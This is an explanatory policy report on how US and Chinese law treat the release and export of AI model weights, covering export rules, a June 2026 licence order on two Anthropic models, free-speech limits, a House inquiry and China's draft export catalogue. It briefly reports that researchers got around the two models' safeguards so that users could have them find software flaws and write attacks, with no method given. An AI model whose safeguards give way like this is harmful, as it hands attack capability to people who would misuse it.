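No federal law in the United States makes a developer wait before publishing a model's weights. The government has strong powers to control exports of technology that a company keeps private, but its export rules don't cover technology that is already public. The government also hasn't decided whether it wants fewer powerful open models or just more American ones.

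### Three aims that conflict

American officials want to spread American models abroad, keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and rival states, and make American companies less dependent on Chinese models. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, includes a version of each aim.

The plan describes open models as valuable to start-ups, companies with confidential data, and researchers. It argues that open models could become the standard in parts of business and research worldwide, so the United States needs leading ones of its own. It lets developers choose between open and closed release, and proposes easier access to computing for start-ups and universities.

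Under the plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is also to check the strongest models for national security risks and Chinese models for signs of state censorship. But the plan has no rule for cases where its aims conflict, as with an American open model that would win customers back from Qwen but also help people break into networks.

Spreading an open-weight model abroad also spreads it to rivals. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes linked to the military, described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Trying to reduce American companies' reliance on Chinese models also helps rivals. Companies will switch more readily if an American model is as good and as cheap, which gives American developers a reason to publish stronger weights that rivals can use too.

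The conflict is mildest when an American model only matches the models Chinese developers have published. Releasing it adds little risk, because criminals could already download something as good, and it still gives American companies an alternative to the Chinese ones. A model well ahead of the Chinese ones would attract more users but also add more risk.

### What export law counts as an export

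The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS can require a licence for a model's weights only if the EAR cover the weights and the developer is exporting them.

If an American developer has unpublished weights that BIS controls, emailing them to a customer in Toronto is an export. Giving them to a Canadian engineer in Seattle is also an export, known as a deemed export, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

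The EAR exclude most technology and software that the public can obtain without restrictions on sharing it further, and model weights posted on Hugging Face for anyone to download normally qualify. A developer may therefore need a licence to send weights to one foreigner but not to post them publicly.

The exclusion exists to protect textbooks, journals and open-source software. Requiring a licence for these would burden American researchers without keeping anything from foreigners. Weights released under the MIT licence easily qualify for the exclusion. It less clearly covers weights whose developer approves each downloader or forbids people to share copies.

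The exclusion is part of a regulation, so the Commerce Department could narrow it. The exclusion already has exceptions. Some publicly available encryption software stays under the EAR unless its publisher meets certain conditions, and since 2020 the rules have also covered files posted online that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun. The gun files are probably the closer precedent for a dangerous model, because people can download and use either one without the expertise needed to make it.

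### How the Diffusion Rule treated weights

The government came closest to a general control on weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. It exempted published weights. It was also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open model, since a foreign buyer could download that one instead.

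Each strong open release would therefore have loosened the control on closed weights. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as the UK's AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks, the control on a given closed model might have lasted only about that long. The rule could have delayed a rival state trying to buy or copy the newest closed model, but it would not have affected criminals who use open ones.

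Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The announcement ended the rule in practice, and in June 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* described it as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

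### How the Commerce Department stopped two closed models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Its less powerful models stayed available.

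The letter followed reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used this method could have the models find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the concerns came from Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models shared them.

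BIS calls such an order an "is-informed" letter, because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one so broadly.

Mayer Brown identifies several weaknesses in the letter's legal basis. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name an item for which Mythos or Fable was needed. The letter also applied to the models themselves, whereas the Diffusion Rule had controlled weights.

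The letter also treated API access as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS didn't already have that power, though legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already claims.

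The order also applied to every foreigner in the world, even though one of the two legal provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a company in a third country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

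Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger has fewer arguments available than in an ordinary case.

On 26 June, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the whole requirement four days later, after a review of its national security concerns. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and the lawsuit was still pending. The final letter stated that a licence was "no longer required", but did not settle whether the law had ever required one.

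A company therefore can't tell from this episode whether API access is an export, or whether the department would treat another developer the same way. In February, the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out.

### Why the same order couldn't stop a published model

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 11 June, the letter of 12 June would have achieved very little. Anthropic could have closed its own service, but people in many countries would already have had copies. The law would have been just as much of an obstacle, because the military-intelligence provision covers only items subject to the EAR, and published weights generally aren't.

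The release of GLM-5.3 in August illustrates the difference between the aims of American policy and the reach of American law. The model nearly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, but its release needed no American licence because a Chinese company was publishing its own model from China.

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans need a licence to export. Z.ai was already on it, but Hugging Face's staff could still download GLM-5.2 and use it to investigate the July break-in, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025 and describes this as a way to block American access to their technology, but Z.ai's case suggests that listing them would not do so.

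The June order also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 for defence. American organisations that operate and protect critical infrastructure were among the first to regain access. If a government can act quickly only against closed models, it may end up restricting models whose developers can watch for misuse while unmonitored models remain available.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the danger from open models, but only at the right chokepoints. An obvious one is the American chips used for training. Another possible one is just before publication, while the weights are still private. The Commerce Department could tell an American developer that posting the weights online is an export and needs a licence. The developer would reply that publishing the weights takes them outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and would almost certainly also object on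 constitutional grounds.

### The First Amendment obstacle

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the press. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

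Danger can sometimes justify restraining publication, at least temporarily. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. The outcome shows that an order achieves little once people it doesn't bind can publish the same information.

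Whether weights count as speech is unsettled. The nearest precedents come from disputes over computer code:

- *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*: Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the need for an export licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because officials had no firm deadline for deciding and applicants had no adequate route to a court. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule.
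- *Junger v. Daley*: in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
- *Universal City Studios v. Corley*: in 2001, a third court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order was aimed at what the program did, and not at any idea it expressed.

A developer would argue that weights are information, that researchers learn from them, and that a model's purpose is to produce language. The government would answer that nobody wrote the weights or can read them as a programmer reads code, so publishing them is closer to handing out a machine. The government's argument seems stronger for weights than it was for encryption code, but it wouldn't extend to a research paper explaining how the developer trained the model.

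If judges followed *Corley*, they would ask whether a limit on releasing weights serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricts much more speech than that purpose requires. A ban on all open weights would probably fail this test, because most open models are small and harmless. A short delay for models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests would be more likely to pass, particularly if officials had to decide by a deadline and a court could review their decision promptly.

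Foreign developers have weaker protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the recipient asked for it. An American researcher or host could make a similar argument against a ban on downloading Qwen.

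A president who wanted such a ban would also have difficulty using the usual economic sanctions statute, because Congress has exempted "informational materials" from it. In 2020, judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok's sale or closure, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A ban on Chinese weights would thus be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress passed it, but the government would still need evidence of a danger that milder measures couldn't address.

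The government has much more freedom as a customer. It can decide which software its agencies buy and what its contractors use on federal work. This may help explain why so many American proposals concern the use of Chinese models rather than their publication.

### What the House investigation found

In April 2026, the House of Representatives committees on homeland security and on competition with China began investigating American companies that use Chinese open models. They wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. According to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China, the inquiry also considered whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

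The companies use the models for ordinary work. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the findings by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

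Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers. Spending figures therefore give little idea of how widely American companies use these models, and a restriction on payments to China wouldn't affect either company. The models run on American servers, and the committees accepted that this makes the risk of sending customers' data directly to China much smaller.

Anysphere's case supports the committees' complaint about hidden origins. The company built its flagship programming model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A company that buys such a product may not know it is using a Chinese model.

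The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China, released on 20 November, compares these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. American phone companies bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen, both Republicans, fear the same will happen with AI. They also say a model can be harder to trace than network equipment, because people can copy, rename and alter it.

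DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could move away from most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer keeps the next version closed or changes the licence. Airbnb would then lose access to improvements, which is a milder dependence than needing a foreign supplier to keep a network running.

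The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. A second military buyer asked for an offline system that could run models from four Chinese companies. These documents show that the Chinese military values the models, but they don't show that an American company helps it by running a copy of Qwen on the company's own servers.

The report makes 12 recommendations, and Smalley (2026) lists the main ones in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want the government to build up American open models, test Chinese models systematically, and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list for buyers of the models in a product and where they came from. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge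 Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the chairmen asked President Trump to give American open developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products.

### The dispute over distillation

The House report also finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers collecting these models' answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which conceal where requests come from.

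The White House had made a similar accusation in an April 2026 memo, in which Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*). Kratsios promised to help American companies detect such distillation and to look for ways to punish those responsible. China rejected the charge and urged the United States to "discard prejudice" (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*).

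Account records can show that a company collected answers, but not how much of the resulting model's ability came from those answers rather than from the company's own data and engineering. Measuring that would require training the model again without the answers, which only the developer could realistically do. The evidence that distillation happened is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explains most of China's progress.

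Existing law gives American developers few good ways to respond to distillation. Their terms of service forbid it, but a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that used false names, and copyright gives little or no protection to text that a machine wrote by itself. In the week of the Kratsios memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would set up a process to identify foreign actors who extract "key technical features" of closed American models and punish them, including with sanctions.

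PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* calls the bill the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among its possible targets. It adds that American laboratories worry about less safe copies and about competitors that undercut their prices, though only the first worry concerns public safety.

Sanctions would affect developers that charge for commercial use more than those that don't. If sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, American hosts could no longer pay it for the commercial agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires. A model under the MIT licence requires no payment or commercial agreement, so companies might well keep using it. The threat of sanctions could therefore encourage Chinese developers to choose more permissive licences for the American market.

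In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April report on how China acquires American technology, the House Select Committee on China also backed two bills that would tighten controls at different points, the Remote Access Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The second would require a licence to export advanced AI chips to countries of concern. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

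### Which measures reduce the spread of capabilities

Most of these measures change what American companies use without changing what a criminal can download.

| Measure | Who can obtain a dangerous capability | Whose models Americans use |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for access to a closed model | Fewer people, while the order lasts | Customers may turn to open or foreign models |
| Limits on chip exports to China | May delay the next Chinese model | Little immediate effect |
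| Sanctions for distillation | May delay the next Chinese model | May discourage use of the developers targeted |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal work | No change | Fewer Chinese models |
| Disclosure or a bill of materials | No change | Probably fewer Chinese models |
| Computing and purchases for American open models | More people, if the models beat existing open ones | More American models |

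A recent attack in South Korea illustrates the difference. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks and other financial institutions there in late September and early October. The attacker could still have used the model if American companies had stopped using DeepSeek the previous year.

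A ban on Chinese models in sensitive work can still be justified on other grounds. It reduces the risk that a hidden fault or planted behaviour will disrupt a power company.

Action against distillation might delay dangerous capabilities, because it applies before a model exists. If defenders close half of the remaining openings every six months, each extra month before an equivalent open model appears lets them close about 11% of what is left. Nobody has shown how many months, if any, such action would add.

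### The position in December 2026

American developers can still publish weights without federal permission. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The assessment is voluntary, though executives told the press that skipping it would be risky.

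On 4 August, officials told companies that American open-weight models were exempt. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go through the tests, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that an open model might face review later if its abilities advanced sharply.

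The exemption makes some sense while American open models trail the best closed ones, because the government will already have tested something stronger, but it makes less sense for a developer that publishes its best model. Meta has promised to release the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, and Ramkumar names Meta among the companies that might not have to take part. A developer can correct a mistake about a closed model after release, so on safety grounds testing before release matters more for an open one.

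Outsiders can't check exactly where the government draws the line. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

Support for American open models has also been weaker in practice than in the 2025 plan. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented a further executive order and an agreement with AI companies, both of 29 September, as a sign that the administration prefers working with companies to regulating them. No executive order devoted to open-weight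 models is publicly known, and on 20 November the House chairmen were still asking Trump for federal help for the models' developers.

Two days before that appeal, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a ChinaTechNews copy of the report, describes the idea as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose its use of Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule.

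## Checking what Chinese policy wants and how its export rules treat open release

The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but it has let many releases go ahead. Its draft export rules of October 2026 would put the largest and strongest Chinese models on a list of restricted technologies. Open releases of those models would still get an automatic licence as soon as the developer reports them to the Ministry of Commerce.

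### Two aims in one speech

On 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, set out four views on how countries should develop AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the first, he urged them to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he called for more awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control. Some observers nonetheless took the line on open source as a promise that China would keep publishing weights whatever the risk.

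*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the speech left the balance between these aims undecided. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, where it meant sharing technology in general. Xi had already paired the two aims in 2014, when he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, likewise requires the state to give them equal weight.

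"Control" is also a broad word in such speeches. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Webster cites, notes that it covers more than an AI system escaping its operators. A developer therefore can't learn from the speech whether it may publish its next model. Officials' rules and what they have allowed so far are better guides.

### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

Webster infers that Chinese officials must have found the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because they could have stopped any of these releases, by law or by other means, and didn't. The inference is fair if someone in government assessed the models before release. If nobody did, their inaction shows only that officials weren't worried enough to assess them.

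The Chinese state gains a good deal from the releases. DeepSeek showed that China was not as far behind as foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. Companies around the world now build on Chinese models, which may improve their view of China and bring business to Chinese cloud providers. Cheap open models also undercut American developers' high prices, which suits a government whose companies can't buy the best American chips.

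Webster doubts the prediction, often made by foreign observers, that Beijing will turn against open models once dissidents can use them to organise. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and use the large platforms, so the state could probably trace anyone who tried to reach a mass audience. Developers also train political limits into the weights, and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. The hardware argument doesn't apply to small models, which run on a laptop and which users can retrain. But the platform argument applies to models of any size, because a dissident still has to reach an audience.

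Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for China to change its policy. In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego made a similar prediction to Shen (2026). He said that as open models approached the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release.

When Webster wrote in August, the latest British and American tests had found Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking. GLM-5.3 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro soon narrowed that gap. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft export rules appeared, so either Chinese officials tolerate that level of ability in a public model or they hadn't measured it.

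Beijing's attitude to such models is also mixed. AsiaOne reports that Mythos worried the government and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions. A state can want such a model for itself without wanting others to have it. So far, the known victims of attacks with Chinese open models have mostly been abroad, such as the South Korean banks that were broken into. A serious attack on Chinese hospitals or power companies would probably change more minds in Beijing than another test result would.

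### From the July talks to the October draft

Officials began preparing the new rules in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). The work therefore began before officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

The published draft is much milder than that idea. It does not restrict foreigners' access through apps and APIs, and it makes open release easy. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had changed the technical limits on some AI items since an earlier version, and that many of the companies' concerns had shaped the draft. It is hard to know how much the industry's warning about competing abroad mattered, since officials may never have settled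 on the stricter option.

A failed takeover probably influenced the draft at least as much. Manus, which had developed an AI agent (a program that carries out multistep tasks by itself) in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine 南风窗, recounts the case and credits it with pushing the new export policy forward.

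The ministries of commerce and of science and technology published the rules on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). The announcement proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones at all. The government has kept and revised such a catalogue since 2001.

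The ministry's spokesperson gave two main reasons for the AI items, which match the two aims in Xi's speech. The first is to keep AI under human control and to keep tools that could attack critical infrastructure away from "non-state actors" and other malicious users. The second is to encourage open source and sharing. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave a third reason in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). He argued that some countries restrict China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and that the catalogue prevents China's best technologies from being "cherry-picked".

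### Which models the draft restricts

According to 南风窗, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Since the ministry treats installing a restricted model abroad as an export, the restriction must cover the weights.

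The compute test probably catches no published model yet. ChinaTalk estimates that no Chinese model released so far exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and a rough calculation supports this. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each token of training text and each parameter the model uses to process it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. To reach the threshold, Alibaba would have had to train it on

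10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 175 trillion. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. With the same amount of text, the newer model would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The rule of thumb leaves out the trial-and-error training that developers add afterwards, but that would have to be nearly four times as large as everything before it to close the gap.

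The parameter test covers more models, because a developer can add parameters without using them all for every token. 南风窗 lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but the magazine ranks it in the world's top ten, so it would meet the third test.

That third test is the hardest for a developer to apply. Neither 南风窗 nor Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, names the ranking that would count. The choice matters because a model like Kimi K3 can rank much higher on general tests than on hacking tests. A model can also enter or leave the top ten because of what other companies release.

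### Data, agents and hacking tools

The draft prohibits exporting models of any size that were trained on China's "core data" and restricts exporting those trained on "important data". The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the most vital parts of the economy, important parts of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a wider class that could cause serious public harm if leaked or altered.

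A chatbot trained on public web pages would normally contain neither, but a small model trained on a power grid's operating records might contain both. A sensible reason to restrict the power-grid model is that models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and anyone with the weights can keep trying to extract that data.

The draft also restricts agent technology that performs above certain levels. An agent meets the planning test if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the steps. Another test covers software that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, and a third covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together. Technology that meets one of these tests can move to the prohibited list if its developer built it mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government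 work.

These limits could matter for open releases, because developers now train their models to work as agents and often also publish the software that runs them as agents. A model with 30 billion parameters could in principle meet a test for agents without meeting any of the tests for large models. It isn't clear whether officials would then treat the weights, the software or both as the restricted technology.

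The draft also prohibits exporting technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restricts exporting technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. GLM-5.3 can do at least some of this work. If officials applied the prohibition to every general model with that ability, they would have to ban the export of China's best open models, which would contradict their promise to make open release easy. They more likely mean purpose-built tools, in which case the prohibition doesn't cover the general models a criminal would download.

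### How the model reaches a foreign user

For a model on the restricted list, how it leaves China matters most. The spokesperson said officials will ask whether restricted technology moves out of the country. The ministry doesn't count API access as an export of the model, because the weights stay with the developer. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June, when it treated foreigners' access to two Anthropic models as an export.

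| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the rules |
| Lightweight copy on the user's own device | Outside the rules |
| Weights already public | Exempt |
| New open release of weights | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation of unpublished weights on a foreign company's computers | Ordinary licence |
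| Sale of the technology to a foreign owner | Ordinary licence |

The announcement exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. For later releases, the spokesperson promised automatic licences and other conveniences, so that companies can "basically" export as soon as they report. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between models already published and those published in future.

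The ministry treats some other exports just as leniently, including Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. It also promises extra support for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. This support favours some countries over others, although Yuyuan Tantian contrasted the draft with the American Diffusion Rule, which treated countries differently. That preference doesn't affect open weights, since people in any country can download them.

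So under the draft, as under American export law, giving unpublished weights to one foreign company can be harder than publishing them worldwide. An American government that wanted to change this would have to contend with the First Amendment. China's courts offer developers no comparable protection, so the ministry could withdraw the automatic licence by revising its own rules.

### A small release and a very large one

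Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B came out in December, while the draft was pending. Its 35 billion parameters are less than 2% of the limit. It uses about 3 billion of them for each token, so training on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, under 1% of the compute threshold. A model this small is very unlikely to be among the ten most capable in the world. Alibaba can publish it without a licence unless it was trained on important data or its agent technology meets one of the separate tests.

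Kimi K3 meets the parameter test with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model needs to meet only one test. Its third place on Artificial Analysis's index would probably have qualified it too. But Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, almost three months before the announcement, and 南风窗 concludes that the exemption for public technology covers them.

A successor of the same size, finished after the final rules take effect, would be fully subject to the restrictions. Moonshot could sell access to it through its API on the first day without a licence. Before publishing the weights, it would have to report the release and receive an automatic licence.

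Moonshot would have more trouble if it wanted to give American hosts the weights a week early so that they could offer the model on release day. Putting unpublished weights on foreign companies' computers requires an ordinary licence. China's technology trade regulations have allowed officials 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to check the signed contract, about nine weeks in all. If the model's revenue halves every four months, that wait would cost about 30% of the revenue that depends on the early copies. Moonshot would do better to publish first and let the hosts download the model with everyone else.

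The same draft rule could discourage staged release by making it easier to publish a model's weights than to share them with a few foreign testers first. A developer that wanted foreign safety researchers to examine the weights before publication would also need the ordinary licence, unless the ministry counted their work as joint research. Testing through an API would need no licence, but it can't show how the model behaves after someone retrains it.

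### What exporters have to do already

The licences depend on a final catalogue, but since 16 October anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the website of the Ministry of Commerce (商务部). This temporary duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry requires registration in four cases: a transfer of ownership to someone abroad, the licensing of Chinese technology for use abroad, a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign ownership or control, and any other case in which the ministry demands it. The duty includes exports that had begun but weren't complete on 16 October.

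Posting weights on Hugging Face isn't named on this list, but it best fits the second case because an open licence gives people abroad the right to use the model. The registration form suits an ordinary sale better than an open release, because it asks for the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. An open release has no price and no particular recipient or destination. The spokesperson said companies must also judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list.

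At least two developers have registered. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure, then released models openly and licensed them for use overseas. English reports translated the sentence differently. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official approval. The Chinese sentence doesn't mention any rights being granted, and the announcement requires companies only to register. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

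The account didn't name the models either. That month MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion parameters, far too few to meet the parameter test. If that was the model MiniMax registered, either it met some other test or the company registered it as a precaution. Registering as a precaution would make sense for a company that depends on the government's goodwill, and it would give the ministry information about more models than the draft covers.

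GLM-5.3 needed no registration, even though it raised the most concern about hacking. Z.ai had released it in August, before the duty began.

### What the state gains from a nearly automatic licence

A licence that officials grant at once won't keep a model from anyone, but it gives the state a register of releases. Before each release, the ministry learns which company plans to publish which model and can still stop it.

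Officials would learn little about a model's dangers from the register. The current form covers the parties and the deal, and a release that immediately follows the report leaves no time for tests. DeepSeek's own release policy, which includes tests of unfiltered models, would require more than this procedure does. To catch a dangerous model before publication, officials will need evidence from the developer or a delay to gather it themselves.

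The draft would also give the state a legal basis for refusing. China has long used automatic licences to monitor trade in ordinary goods, and the law obliges officials to grant them for those goods. The draft would extend automatic licences to restricted technologies, which officials may refuse to license. If officials became worried about open models, they could withdraw the automatic procedure and require an ordinary licence without a new law. The spokesperson's word "basically" may also leave room to hold back a particular release.

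This power has been useful to Beijing before. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue's restricted list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to transfer TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and that permission became part of later negotiations over the app.

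Chinese officials could probably stop a release without the draft. Regulators can summon a company's managers, and Manus lost its buyer before the draft existed. But when officials rely on informal pressure, other companies have to guess which models concern the state. With a published list, companies know this in advance, and officials have a regular procedure for dealing with those models.

For now, the draft restricts foreign buyers much more than criminals. It would stop a company like Meta from acquiring a Chinese developer's unpublished model without permission, but a ransomware gang could still download the next GLM on the day of its release.

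### Whether the rules are final

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final catalogue is publicly known as of 5 December. The temporary duty to register therefore still applies.

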